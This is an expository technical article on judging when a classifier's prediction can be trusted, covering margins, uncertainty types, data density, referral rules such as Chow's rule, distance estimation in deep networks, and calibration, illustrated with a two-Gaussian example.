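# Distance from the decision boundary and density of training data as signs that a classifier's prediction can be trusted

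## Decision boundaries, training data and two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a scan. Its designers collect training examples, each an input paired with its correct class (its label). A learning algorithm then searches a family of candidate rules for assigning classes and picks one that makes few mistakes on those examples. Users apply this rule to new inputs whose labels are unknown.

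Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. Softmax turns these scores into numbers that look like probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The numbers are all positive and add up to 1, and the largest is called the softmax confidence. With two classes, the confidence depends only on the gap d between the scores. It equals 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 0.5 when d is 0 and about 0.95 when d is 3.

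The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one class to another. An input's margin is how far it is from that boundary, which can be measured in two ways. The score margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest class scores, and the geometric margin is the shortest distance from the input to the boundary. People often trust a prediction more when its margin is larger, and have a person check cases close to the boundary. This works where training examples are plentiful but can fail where they are scarce.

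### An example with two classes

Suppose that inputs are points on a plane and belong to one of two equally common classes, blue and red. Each class has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with unit variance in every direction. The blue class is centred at (−1.5, 0) and the red class at (1.5, 0). The training set contains 500 points from each.

For clouds of equal shape, the best rule comes from comparing squared distances to the two centres. Write x₁ for the first coordinate and x₂ for the second, the height. The log-odds of red (the logarithm of the probability of red divided by the probability of blue) are then

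½[(x₁ + 1.5)² + x₂²] − ½[(x₁ − 1.5)² + x₂²] = 3x₁

The height cancels, so the decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0 and the confidence in the predicted class depends only on x₁. A classifier trained on the 1,000 points would learn a slope slightly different from 3, but using exactly 3 keeps the arithmetic simple. The table lists four test inputs. Its last column gives a crude measure of data support, meaning how many training examples lie near an input and how near they are. The distances are typical values for a random training set of this size.

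| Input | Position | Confidence | Distance to boundary | Distance to nearest training point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.1, 0) | 0.574 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |
| B | (1.5, 0) | 0.989 | 1.5 | about 0.1 |
| C | (1.5, 12) | 0.989 | 1.5 | about 9 |
| D | (12, 0) | almost exactly 1 | 12 | about 7.5 |

B is in the middle of the red cloud. C has the same first coordinate as B and therefore the same confidence, although its nearest training point is about nine units away. D is also well outside the cloud, but it has the highest confidence of the four, about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ below 1. Common neural networks provably behave similarly far from their training data.

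### Overlap and ignorance

The low confidence at A is accurate. The clouds overlap almost evenly there, and about 43 of every 100 inputs at that spot are blue. Even a designer who knew both distributions exactly would misclassify 6.7% of all inputs. This kind of uncertainty is called aleatoric, from the Latin word for dice. It exists because the classes overlap, so even a million more training points would not reduce it. Photographs can be ambiguous in the same way. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) shows small images that were each labelled by around fifty people. Everyone agreed on some pictures of cats and planes, but people disagreed about a blurred ship and a blurred bird.

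Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, so more data or a better model could reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put the odds at fifty-fifty in both cases. They could look the word up in a dictionary, but they have no way to learn the result of the toss in advance.

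At C, the figure 0.989 reflects only aleatoric uncertainty. If the log-odds formula still holds at a height of 12, 1.1% of the inputs there are blue. Uncertainty about whether it holds there is epistemic, and softmax does not measure it. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) makes a corresponding point about neural networks. Their normalised scores need not capture uncertainty about the model, and an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike the training data. Kendall and Gal trained a network to label every pixel of a street scene and to estimate both kinds of uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate rose along the edges of objects and for objects far from the camera. In one image the network failed to mark out a footpath, and the epistemic estimate rose there but the aleatoric estimate did not.

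The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman draw two classes that overlap when the designer records one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added, so uncertainty that looked irreducible disappears. Researchers also disagree about what they are measuring. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought and show that some contradict each other on a toy case. Suppose a learner has ruled out everything except two possibilities, "certainly class 1" and "certainly class 0". Its epistemic uncertainty is at the maximum if defined as disagreement among the surviving models, but near the minimum if defined by the number of surviving models, since only two are left. Another school equates epistemic uncertainty with distance from the training data, so the answer depends on how many examples lie near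 the input. It is safer to treat data support and epistemic uncertainty as separate. Distance from the data can be computed and is a reason to suspect ignorance, but a person who knows the true rule from another source has no epistemic uncertainty at C, however empty the region is.

### What the training data leave open

Two candidates for the true rule are the straight rule, under which the log-odds of red are 3x₁ everywhere, and the flipped rule, under which they are 3x₁ up to a height of 6 and −3x₁ above it. Only about one draw in a billion lands above 6, so the chance that the training set contains such a point is about one in a million. Without such a point, the two rules give the same probabilities on all the training data, so the training data can't show which one is true. The rules also agree at A, B and D, but at C the straight rule gives red a probability of 98.9%, while the flipped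 rule gives blue that probability.

A new test set from the same source would not distinguish between them either, because it would also have no points in that region. The flip does not need to be abrupt. A boundary that leaned to the right above height 6, by one unit per unit of height, would also leave C on the blue side.

A learning algorithm that outputs the straight rule therefore gets its answer at C from its inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to settle what the training data leave open. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that every learning method needs such assumptions. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Exactly k^(n−m) functions fit everything seen so far. For any unseen input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of those functions assign it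 each of the k labels, so the data give no reason to prefer one label over another. The paper's example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. The learner sees that 4 maps to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function f(x) = x fits and maps 0 to 0, while a cubic fits equally well and maps 0 to 9. Most people choose the simple function because of a preference they had before they saw the three values.

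One can overstate this result. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues against the sceptical view that all learning algorithms equally lack justification. Many standard methods take a model as an input alongside the data, and users can justify their output relative to that model. The example fits this description, since 0.989 is the correct confidence at both B and C if the data come from two Gaussian clouds. However, there are hundreds of training points at B to help test that assumption and none at C.

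Stronger assumptions also make uncertainty look smaller. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a learner that considers only straight boundaries with one that also allows quadratic curves. On the same data, every straight boundary that fits puts a certain new input in the positive class, while some of the fitting curves put it in the positive class and others in the negative. Similarly, nearly every straight line that fits the 1,000 points well leaves the input at C on the red side, but this near-agreement comes from considering only straight lines.

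The problem also occurs in production-grade systems. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained sets of such models for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The models in each set differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that starts the training. They scored about equally well on held-out data from the training source but diverged on stress tests, which use inputs of practical interest that ordinary test sets do not cover. As in the example, each training run returned a rule that agreed with the others near the data, and chance decided which rule it was.

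*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that whether more data reduces epistemic uncertainty depends on where the data come from, although the usual definition of the term implies that more data would reduce it. In Young's construction, every training example comes from one location, where labels are fair coin flips, and a hidden bit fixes the label at a second location. The second label stays completely uncertain however many examples are collected from the first location, but a single observation at the second location reveals it. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data collected in a different way can remove.

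C is close to a pure case of the latter. A designer would need about a billion more draws from the two clouds to expect even one point above height 6, but one labelled example taken at C would shift the odds between the straight and the flipped rule by a factor of 90. Young also covers this in-between case, where the training source rarely reaches the region, and finds that n samples achieve almost nothing there unless the share that lands in the region is at least on the order of 1/n.

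### Referral and the engineering idea of safety

A classifier can refer an input, which means withholding its prediction and passing the case to a person or another system. This is called the reject option and dates back to work around 1970. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for using it. Ambiguity rejection is for regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, because the classes overlap or the family of candidate rules is too simple. Novelty rejection is for inputs too unlike anything in the training set. In the example, A calls for ambiguity rejection, and C and D call for novelty rejection.

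The most common mechanism handles only A. As *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes it, the system refers any case whose highest class probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, it refers A and accepts B, C and D. A novelty check is usually a separate filter in front of the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter can work with any predictor but makes no use of the predictor's output. Both mechanisms are called a "reject option", so a reader has to check which uncertainty a given paper is about.

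*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) places referral within a general account of safety, defined as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if it is severe enough. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known, and epistemic uncertainty arises when they are unknown or only partly known. Ordinary training addresses risk by minimising average error on the training examples. It does not address the possibility that those examples come from the wrong source or are missing from large parts of the input space, where the learned rule depends entirely on inductive bias. Varshney thinks this matters most in medical diagnosis, lending and sentencing, where errors do serious damage and data are often unrepresentative, and much less in choosing the top news story on a web portal.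 *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) extends this concern to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, whose range of possible outcomes is too large for training examples to cover even thinly.

The obvious alternative is the one that *Safe Design*, an essay on engineering practice, considers: a design is safe to the extent that it reduces risk. But Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, who sorted 24 principles from the safety literature into four categories, found that important aspects of engineers' methods make better sense once one separates risk from uncertainty. Varshney carries their four categories over to machine learning:

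- Inherently safe design removes a hazard altogether, as when the builder of an airship does without hydrogen. The counterpart is a model simple enough for people to inspect, or one that leaves out features with no causal link to the outcome.
- Safety reserves are safety factors and safety margins. A safety factor is the ratio between the greatest load that a structure bears without failing and the load for which engineers designed it; a safety margin is the difference between the two. The counterpart is a rule whose error stays close to the best achievable, by ratio or by difference, even under the worst plausible conditions.
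- Safe fail means that a system stays safe when it cannot do its job, like an electrical fuse or a dead man's switch on a train. Referral belongs here.
- Procedural safeguards are measures such as audits, training and warnings.

A classifier's margin is the distance from an input to the point where the predicted class changes, and a prediction can be wrong on either side of that point. An engineer's safety margin is measured to a point of failure established by test or calculation, so a classification margin is not automatically a safety margin. The two are similar at B, where training points on both sides fixed the position of the boundary and the error rate at a margin of 1.5 is 1.1%. The margin at C is also 1.5, but no observations fixed the position of the boundary there.

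Safe fail is limited because it needs time and a sound trigger. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that a system that must act within milliseconds cannot wait for a human opinion and can only stop in some reasonable way. Varshney also criticises the standard trigger, which refers inputs near the decision boundary to a person and so assumes that confidence grows with distance from the boundary. He finds this assumption reasonable where training examples are dense, because the boundary there runs through the region where the classes overlap. Where examples are sparse, he calls the distance "fairly meaningless", and he recommends that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of features.

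He argues this in a single paragraph, with no experiment and no threshold for when data is too sparse. Under the straight rule, the margin at C is perfectly informative, and a policy of referring every unusual input would lose many correct predictions. Anyone setting such a policy needs to know when a large margin is evidence that a prediction is right. That requires information besides the margin, since B and C have the same margin.

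## Measuring how far an input lies from the decision boundary

The score margin takes almost no extra computation, because it is the difference between two numbers the classifier has already computed. The geometric margin is harder to compute, but it is a real distance, so it can be compared across classifiers on the same space.

### Linear classifiers

With two classes, red and blue, f(x) is the red score minus the blue score. In a linear classifier, f(x) = w·x + b, where w contains one weight for each feature and b is a constant. The classifier predicts red when f(x) is positive and blue when it is negative. The score margin is |f(x)|, and the decision boundary is the set of inputs where f(x) = 0.

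To find the distance, start at x and walk a distance t in the direction u, a vector of length 1. The score difference becomes f(x) + t(w·u), so the walk reaches the boundary when t(w·u) = −f(x). It is shortest in the direction that makes |w·u| largest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality |w·u| is at most ‖w‖, the length of w, and it equals ‖w‖ when u points along w or directly against it. The geometric margin is therefore

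|w·x + b| / ‖w‖

In the example, w = (3, 0) and b = 0. At B, the score margin is 4.5 and the distance is 4.5/3 = 1.5. Doubling the weights raises the score margin at B to 9 and ‖w‖ to 6, so the distance is still 1.5. No input changes class, but the softmax confidence at B rises from 0.989 to 0.9999. A score margin is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the classifier's weights.

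Within a single linear classifier for two classes, the score margin and the distance to the boundary rank inputs in the same order, since ‖w‖ is the same for every input. With three or more classes, the two rankings can differ, because each pair of classes i and j has its own boundary, whose distance is the score gap divided by ‖w_i − w_j‖. Suppose the predicted class scores 2 higher than class A and 3 higher than class B, and the lengths ‖w_i − w_j‖ are 1 for A and 3 for B. The score margin is 2, set by class A, but the nearest boundary is the one with class B, at a distance of 1.

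### Deep networks

The boundary of a deep network is usually curved and has no such formula. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) notes that computing the exact distance is intractable in general, so practitioners choose among substitutes. To compare these, suppose a network has learned the score difference 3 tanh(x₁) instead of 3x₁. Tanh rises steeply through zero and then levels off at 1. The boundary is still x₁ = 0 and B is still 1.5 away from it, but the score difference at B is now 2.7 and has almost stopped growing.

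**The logit gap.** Logits are a network's class scores before softmax, and the gap between the top two is the score margin. It requires no computation beyond the prediction itself. The margin doesn't measure distance, but it can still be useful if it ranks inputs in the same order as distance would. Ngnawé and colleagues tested this on 32 image classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training set includes images altered to provoke errors. They estimated distances for 10,000 test images and computed Kendall's rank correlation between the margins and the distances, which is 1 when the two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 when they agree on half. The correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, so the rankings agreed on between 64% and about 92% of pairs. Only two models had correlations below 0.68.

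This matters when the gap is used to flag fragile predictions, meaning those that can flip when each pixel value changes by at most 8 steps out of 255. With the threshold set to catch 95% of fragile images, it also flagged 12% of the non-fragile ones in the best model and 83% in the worst. For the two weak models, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network that uses the model's internal features to predict the distance, which raised the correlations from 0.28 to 0.57 and from 0.43 to 0.62.

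**A local linear approximation.** For a nonlinear classifier, the linear formula still works approximately if we replace w with the gradient of the score gap, which is the gap's rate of change in each input coordinate. The estimated distance is the gap divided by the length of the gradient. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) describes a training method by Elsayed and colleagues that uses this estimate to push examples away from the boundary, either in the input space or at a hidden layer. The estimate requires computing a gradient for each rival class.

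A proof in *Neural Expansion* (2026) shows where the error comes from. At the boundary g + ts + R = 0, where g is the score gap at the input, t is the distance along a chosen direction, s is the gap's slope in that direction and R is the part of the gap's change that a straight line misses. The distance is therefore t = −(g + R)/s. The approximation drops R, which can be positive or negative. At B the slope of 3 tanh(x₁) is only 0.54, so the estimate is 2.7/0.54, or about 5, more than three times the true distance. If the network had learned x₁³ instead, the estimate would be 0.5, a third of the true distance. With a known upper limit on the size of R, the same derivation gives a guaranteed lower bound on the distance.

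**A search for the smallest change that flips the class.** An adversarial attack searches for a small change to the input that alters the prediction. If it finds one of length 1.6, the boundary is at most 1.6 away. The search therefore gives an upper bound and may overestimate the distance, which is more dangerous than underestimating it when a large distance is taken as a sign of safety. It also takes many passes through the network for each input, too many for real-time use according to Ngnawé and colleagues. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) uses such a search to estimate how much of a region lies within a given distance of the boundary. It counts a point only if the attack succeeds within that distance, so the result is a lower bound on the true volume.

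**A Lipschitz bound.** A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. The score gap is zero at the boundary, so if the gap has Lipschitz constant L, an input with gap g is at least g/L from the boundary. This estimate is cautious because the true distance may be larger. The steepest slope of 3 tanh(x₁) is 3, so B, where the gap is 2.7, is at least 2.7/3 = 0.9 from the boundary.

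Once L is known, calculating the bound for each input takes only a division. But finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in all cases. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid L, but it is usually far too large because successive layers rarely stretch the same direction most. The bound then shrinks towards zero and becomes too small to be useful. Designers can account for this during training. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes a 2018 method by Tsuzuku and colleagues that estimates the constant of each linear layer and adjusts the class margins to match as the network trains.

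| Method | Work for each input | Direction of error | Result at B (true distance 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | None beyond the prediction | Not a distance | 2.7 in score units |
| Linear approximation | A gradient for each rival class | Either | 5.0 |
| Search for a flip | Many passes through the network | Never too short | 1.5 or more |
| Lipschitz bound | One division, once L is known | Never too long | 0.9 |

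Exact methods translate the network into logical constraints or an integer program, then either prove that no change within a given distance flips the prediction or find one that does. Ngnawé and colleagues put the practical limit of these methods at about 100,000 activations (outputs of individual units), well below the number in large image models.

### Which space, and which ruler

All of these distances depend on how one describes the input. If x₁ is a length, switching from centimetres to millimetres changes the distance at B from 1.5 to 15. Such a change multiplies every distance by the same factor when the boundary is a single straight line, so it does not change the ranking, but it can reverse the ranking when the boundary is bent. Suppose an input is red only if both coordinates are positive. The point (1, 3) is then 1 unit from the boundary and (2, 1.5) is 1.5 units away. Multiplying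 the first coordinate by 3 turns the points into (3, 3) and (6, 1.5), which are 3 and 1.5 units from the boundary, so the point that was closer is now twice as far away as the other.

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, called standardising, stops the distance from depending on the choice of units. It also gives one standard deviation of blood pressure the same weight as one of age, which may be wrong. The result also depends on how distance is defined. Ngnawé and colleagues measure a change to an image by the largest change in any one pixel value, whereas the formula for linear classifiers above uses straight-line distance.

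Yousefzadeh (2023) argues in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning* that raw pixels describe images poorly, because what a picture shows depends on how groups of pixels relate to each other. He instead measures distance using the features in a network's last hidden layer. The final step from these features to the class scores is linear, so the boundaries there are flat and the distance is quick to compute. For a Swin Transformer, a large image classifier with 1,000 classes, he compresses 1,536 features to 1,000 and finds the nearest point on a boundary in about 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

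The drawback is that distance between features can differ from distance between inputs. A change too small to see can move an image far in feature space, and two quite different images can have the same features. Yousefzadeh treats the learned features as a record of what the network has learned, including any flaws. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the two distances agree when the network's earlier layers preserve distances up to a constant factor near the boundary, but designers cannot assume that this condition holds.

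Some inputs have no natural continuous distance. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (Karr and Ruane, 2026) classifies DNA fragments of 101 letters by the virus they came from. Two fragments are neighbours if they differ in exactly one letter, and a fragment is on the boundary if at least one neighbour has a different predicted class. Karr and Ruane then measure how many other classes appear among a fragment's neighbours and how far the neighbours' predictions agree with its own. They warn that predictions can agree and still be wrong. When they corrupted the training data heavily enough, all four classifiers assigned almost every fragment to the adenovirus, so most fragments shared the same wrong prediction as their neighbours.

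### From the shortest distance to the chance of a flip

The distance to the boundary is the size of the smallest change to an input that would flip the prediction. It does not measure how likely such a change is, which is what matters for a sensor with ordinary measurement noise. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, define the robustness of a prediction as the probability that it stays the same under the noise expected for that particular input. The probability of a flip is the share of the noise distribution that falls on the other side of the boundary.

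For a straight boundary and Gaussian noise, the chance that noise flips the class depends only on the distance divided by the standard deviation of the noise across the boundary. If that standard deviation is 0.75, B, at distance 1.5, is two standard deviations away and noise flips its class 2.3% of the time. With the bent boundary, where an input is red only if both coordinates are positive, the same noise applied to each coordinate gives different chances at the same distance. The point (1.5, 1.5) is also 1.5 from the boundary, but it can cross on two sides, so its class flips 4.5% of the time. A point diagonally outside the corner at the same distance flips 0.6% of the time, because both coordinates have to become positive at once.

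The chance of a flip also depends on the direction of the noise. If the noise at B has a standard deviation of 3 vertically and 0.75 horizontally, the chance stays at 2.3%, because vertical movement never crosses the line. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the chance rises to 31%.

When no formula is available, Scher and Trügler add random disturbances to the input and count how often the prediction changes. They used 10,000 draws per input on two standard datasets, one of iris flowers and one of radar signals, and found that ranking the inputs by this measure gave a partly different order from ranking them by distance to the boundary. They also tested a network that predicts from ten weather variables whether visibility at Graz airport is below 10 kilometres. The weather data included ten alternative versions of each hour, which provided a realistic noise distribution for each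 prediction. Under this noise, many predictions were almost certain to stay the same, and none was more likely than not to change. They could not have learned these probabilities from the distances found by an adversarial attack.

Scher and Trügler restrict their method to inputs with few dimensions, arguing that samples cannot explore a large space. That seems too strict for estimating a single probability, because with 10,000 draws, a flip rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points in any number of dimensions. The harder problems are specifying a believable noise distribution for a million pixels and detecting flips so rare that 10,000 draws contain none.

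### How much boundary is nearby

The chance that the predicted class flips depends on how much of the boundary lies close to the input, as well as on the distance to the boundary's nearest point. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured this for two network designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16. They used one version of each with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, all trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each of 100 correctly classified test images, they searched for the shortest change that flips the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on until they had 50 directions.

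The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next. The table shows the accuracy of the two ResNet-50 networks after a change of fixed length along the first, second and tenth directions, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Without any change, accuracy was 95.3% for the ordinary network and 90.8% for the adversarially trained one.

| Training | Length of change | First direction | Second | Tenth |
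|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 83.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 10.5% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 17.3% |

A change of length 0.25 harms the ordinary network's performance almost as much along the tenth direction as along the first. At smaller lengths, the shortest direction has a noticeably larger effect than the others, and the adversarially trained network shows a clear step between the first direction and the second. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random directions between the 50 they had found, and the distance mostly rose smoothly there too. They take this as evidence against the older ideas that adversarial examples are isolated points and that they come from sharp spikes in the boundary.

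These distances come from a search, so the true ones may be shorter, and the search stopped at 50 directions before the nearby ones ran out. Even so, a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a random disturbance typically has only about 13% of its length inside a given set of 50 directions. A network's boundary can therefore be very close in dozens of directions while ordinary noise rarely changes its predictions.

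Adversarial training lengthened the distances and flattened the boundary, and it had a much larger effect than the choice of design. The flatter the boundary, the closer the chance of a flip is to the value given by the simple formula for a straight line. The pictures also show that the length of a change in pixel space is a poor guide to how much it alters a picture's meaning. One altered ship could pass for a car at first glance after a change of length 1.12, while a horse was still plainly a horse after a change of length 1.2.

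### Changing the model instead of the input

A geometric margin measures how far an input can move before a fixed classifier changes its prediction. Robustness quantification instead keeps the input fixed and measures how far the model's probability distribution can change before the prediction does. *Robustness and uncertainty* (2025) contrasts this with uncertainty quantification, which tries to estimate how much uncertainty there actually is. One can calculate how much error a prediction would withstand, even though nobody can measure how wrong a model is about data it has never seen.

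*Robustness quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, 2025) introduced the method, building on earlier work on imprecise probabilities. It applies to generative classifiers, which estimate the joint probability p(c, f) of class c and the combination of features f, and predict the class with the highest value. The robustness of a prediction is the smallest share ε of the model's distribution that has to be replaced to change the prediction, when the replacement can be any distribution.

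The worst replacement puts all its weight on the strongest rival class together with exactly the features observed. Let Δ be the gap between the two highest joint probabilities. The original lead shrinks to (1 − ε)Δ and the rival gains ε, so the two classes draw level when (1 − ε)Δ = ε. This gives

ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

The gap in joint probabilities equals the gap in ordinary class probabilities multiplied by the probability of the features, so this global measure takes into account how rare the features are, which the margin does not. If we treat a square one unit wide around each input in the running example as one combination of features, the robustness is about 0.007 at A, 0.067 at B and 10⁻³¹ at C, although B and C have the same margin. However, a rare combination of features gets a low value even where the model is right, and with many features nearly every combination is rare. The estimate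 of rarity also comes from the model, and at C it depends on the model's assumption that its clouds are bell-shaped.

A local version keeps the model's structure and disturbs its parts. For naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, these parts are the class probabilities and the probabilities of each feature given the class. A share ε of each part may be replaced, and a simple numerical search finds the smallest ε at which the prediction changes.

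Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes classifiers on 25, 50 or 100 examples of artificial data with three classes and four features. They tested the classifiers with and without distribution shift, which occurs when the training and test data come from different sources. They ranked 1,000 test predictions from most to least reliable and tracked accuracy as they accepted more of them. The uncertainty measures performed worse with less data and more shift, but the robustness measures mostly did not.

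Results on real data were more mixed. In *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) compared both robustness measures with six uncertainty measures on 14 public datasets. To score each measure, they progressively set aside the cases it rated least reliable and averaged the classifier's accuracy on the rest. Local robustness came first on 6 datasets with naive Bayes and on 7 with generative forests, a relative of random forests that models the joint distribution. They then made the task harder for naive Bayes by training it on only 50 examples and corrupting each feature value in the training data with 20% probability. Under these conditions, local robustness came first on 9 datasets and the global measure on one.

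One of the six uncertainty measures is the gap between the two highest class probabilities, which for two classes ranks inputs in the same order as the score margin. Local robustness with naive Bayes did better than this gap on 8 of the 14 datasets in the standard setting and on 12 in the harder one. Many of the differences are small, though, and the gap did better in both settings on a dataset of heart scans. The shift was also artificial. Corrupted training values make the model wrong in regions where it has data, which is a different problem from having no data near an input like C.

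Detavernier and De Bock also averaged the two kinds of ranking, with a weight tuned on the training data. For naive Bayes, combining the global measure with an uncertainty measure beat either measure alone on 8 of 14 datasets, even though the global measure was weak by itself. Combining local robustness with an uncertainty measure did so on only 4. For generative forests and local robustness, the tuned weight was 0 or 1 on 12 of the 14 datasets, which amounts to using only one of the two rankings. Detavernier and De Bock consider such extreme weights a possible sign of overfitting.

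## Choosing an acceptance threshold and bounding the error above it

A system that refers inputs with small margins needs a threshold, the smallest margin at which it accepts the classifier's prediction. If the classifier's probabilities are right, how bad errors are compared with referrals determines the threshold. Designers who doubt those probabilities can choose the threshold using a calibration set of labelled examples kept out of training. They can also use this set to calculate an upper bound on the error rate among accepted predictions.

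### Why errors gather near the boundary

Where data are dense, the boundary runs through the overlap of the classes, as Varshney notes. A learning algorithm that makes few mistakes puts it there, where neither class outnumbers the other, because moving it to either side would misclassify more training points. In the example, about 136 of the 1,000 training points lie within 0.5 of the line x₁ = 0 and keep the boundary from shifting. Each unit of distance from the line adds 3 to the log-odds, so one class soon dominates. The table groups all inputs by their distance from the boundary.

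| Distance from the boundary | Share of inputs | Error rate | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 13.6% | 32.4% | 65.9% |
| 0.5 to 1 | 16.6% | 9.9% | 24.8% |
| 1 to 1.5 | 19.6% | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Above 1.5 | 50.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% |

Referring the 30% of inputs that lie within one unit of the boundary would therefore remove about 91% of the errors.

### Chow's rule

The standard way to set the threshold comes from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose an error costs 1, a correct prediction costs nothing and a referral costs c. If p is the probability that the predicted class is correct, accepting the prediction costs 1 − p on average and referring it costs c. Accepting is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

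accept when p ≥ 1 − c

The rule picks the action with the lower expected loss for each input, so it also minimises the total expected loss. With two classes, p is never below 0.5, so referral is never worthwhile if its loss is above 0.5.

If an error counts as a loss of 1 and a referral as a loss of 0.05, the system should accept predictions with a confidence of at least 0.95. In the example, this means 3|x₁| ≥ ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, or a distance of at least 0.98 from the boundary. The system then accepts 70% of inputs and gets 0.9% of those wrong. The average loss per input is 0.021, compared with 0.067 for accepting everything and 0.05 for referring everything.

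*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule for any error costs by replacing 1 − p with the expected cost of the prediction. Suppose red means "safe" and blue means "unsafe", and calling an unsafe input safe costs 10 instead of 1. The system should then accept "safe" only if the probability of blue is below 0.005, which requires a distance of at least 1.76. It would refer B, where the expected cost of accepting is 0.11.

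Chow's rule doesn't require exact probabilities. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, when a referral costs 0.2, it makes no difference whether the probability of a class is above 0.88 or above 0.96, because both exceed the threshold of 0.8. A method can therefore learn which side of the threshold an input is on without estimating the probability.

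### Calibrated scores

The rule requires the classifier to be right about which inputs exceed the threshold. A classifier is calibrated if 95% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.95 are correct, and likewise for every other confidence value. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues, who showed that Chow's rule performs poorly when the probability estimates contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class. If the weights of the classifier in the example were doubled, its confidence would reach 0.95 at a distance of only 0.49, where the error rate is 19%, almost four times the 5% implied by the score.

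Neural networks are often overconfident. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) trained an image classifier whose average confidence on 1,000 held-out photographs was 98.1%, but only 92.4% of its predictions were correct. A common measure of this mismatch is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

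A common fix is to divide all the scores by one constant, chosen using held-out labelled examples. In the example, dividing the doubled scores by 2 would correct them exactly. With two classes, dividing by a constant changes the confidence attached to each margin but not how the inputs rank by confidence.

Calibration alone does not make a score useful for referral. If a classifier guessed at random and gave every input in the example a confidence of 0.5, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores could not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

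### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of inputs on which the system accepts its own prediction, and selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. In the example, selective risk is 6.7% at full coverage, 2.6% at 86% coverage, 0.9% at 70% and 0.3% at 50%. Gogulapati's network had a curve of similar shape, with a selective risk of 3.1% at 90% coverage and 0.16% at 50%. The area under the curve summarises the curve in one number, which Franc and colleagues interpret as the expected selective risk at a coverage chosen uniformly at random.

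Many organisations can't assign a cost to a referral. They can instead set a maximum selective risk and accept as many inputs as possible, or set a minimum coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system accepts an input when its probability of error is below some threshold and may have to choose at random for inputs exactly at the threshold. They call a score proper if it ranks inputs in the same order as their true probability of error. Any proper score is enough to build the best rule. In the example, the margin is proper if the straight rule holds everywhere.

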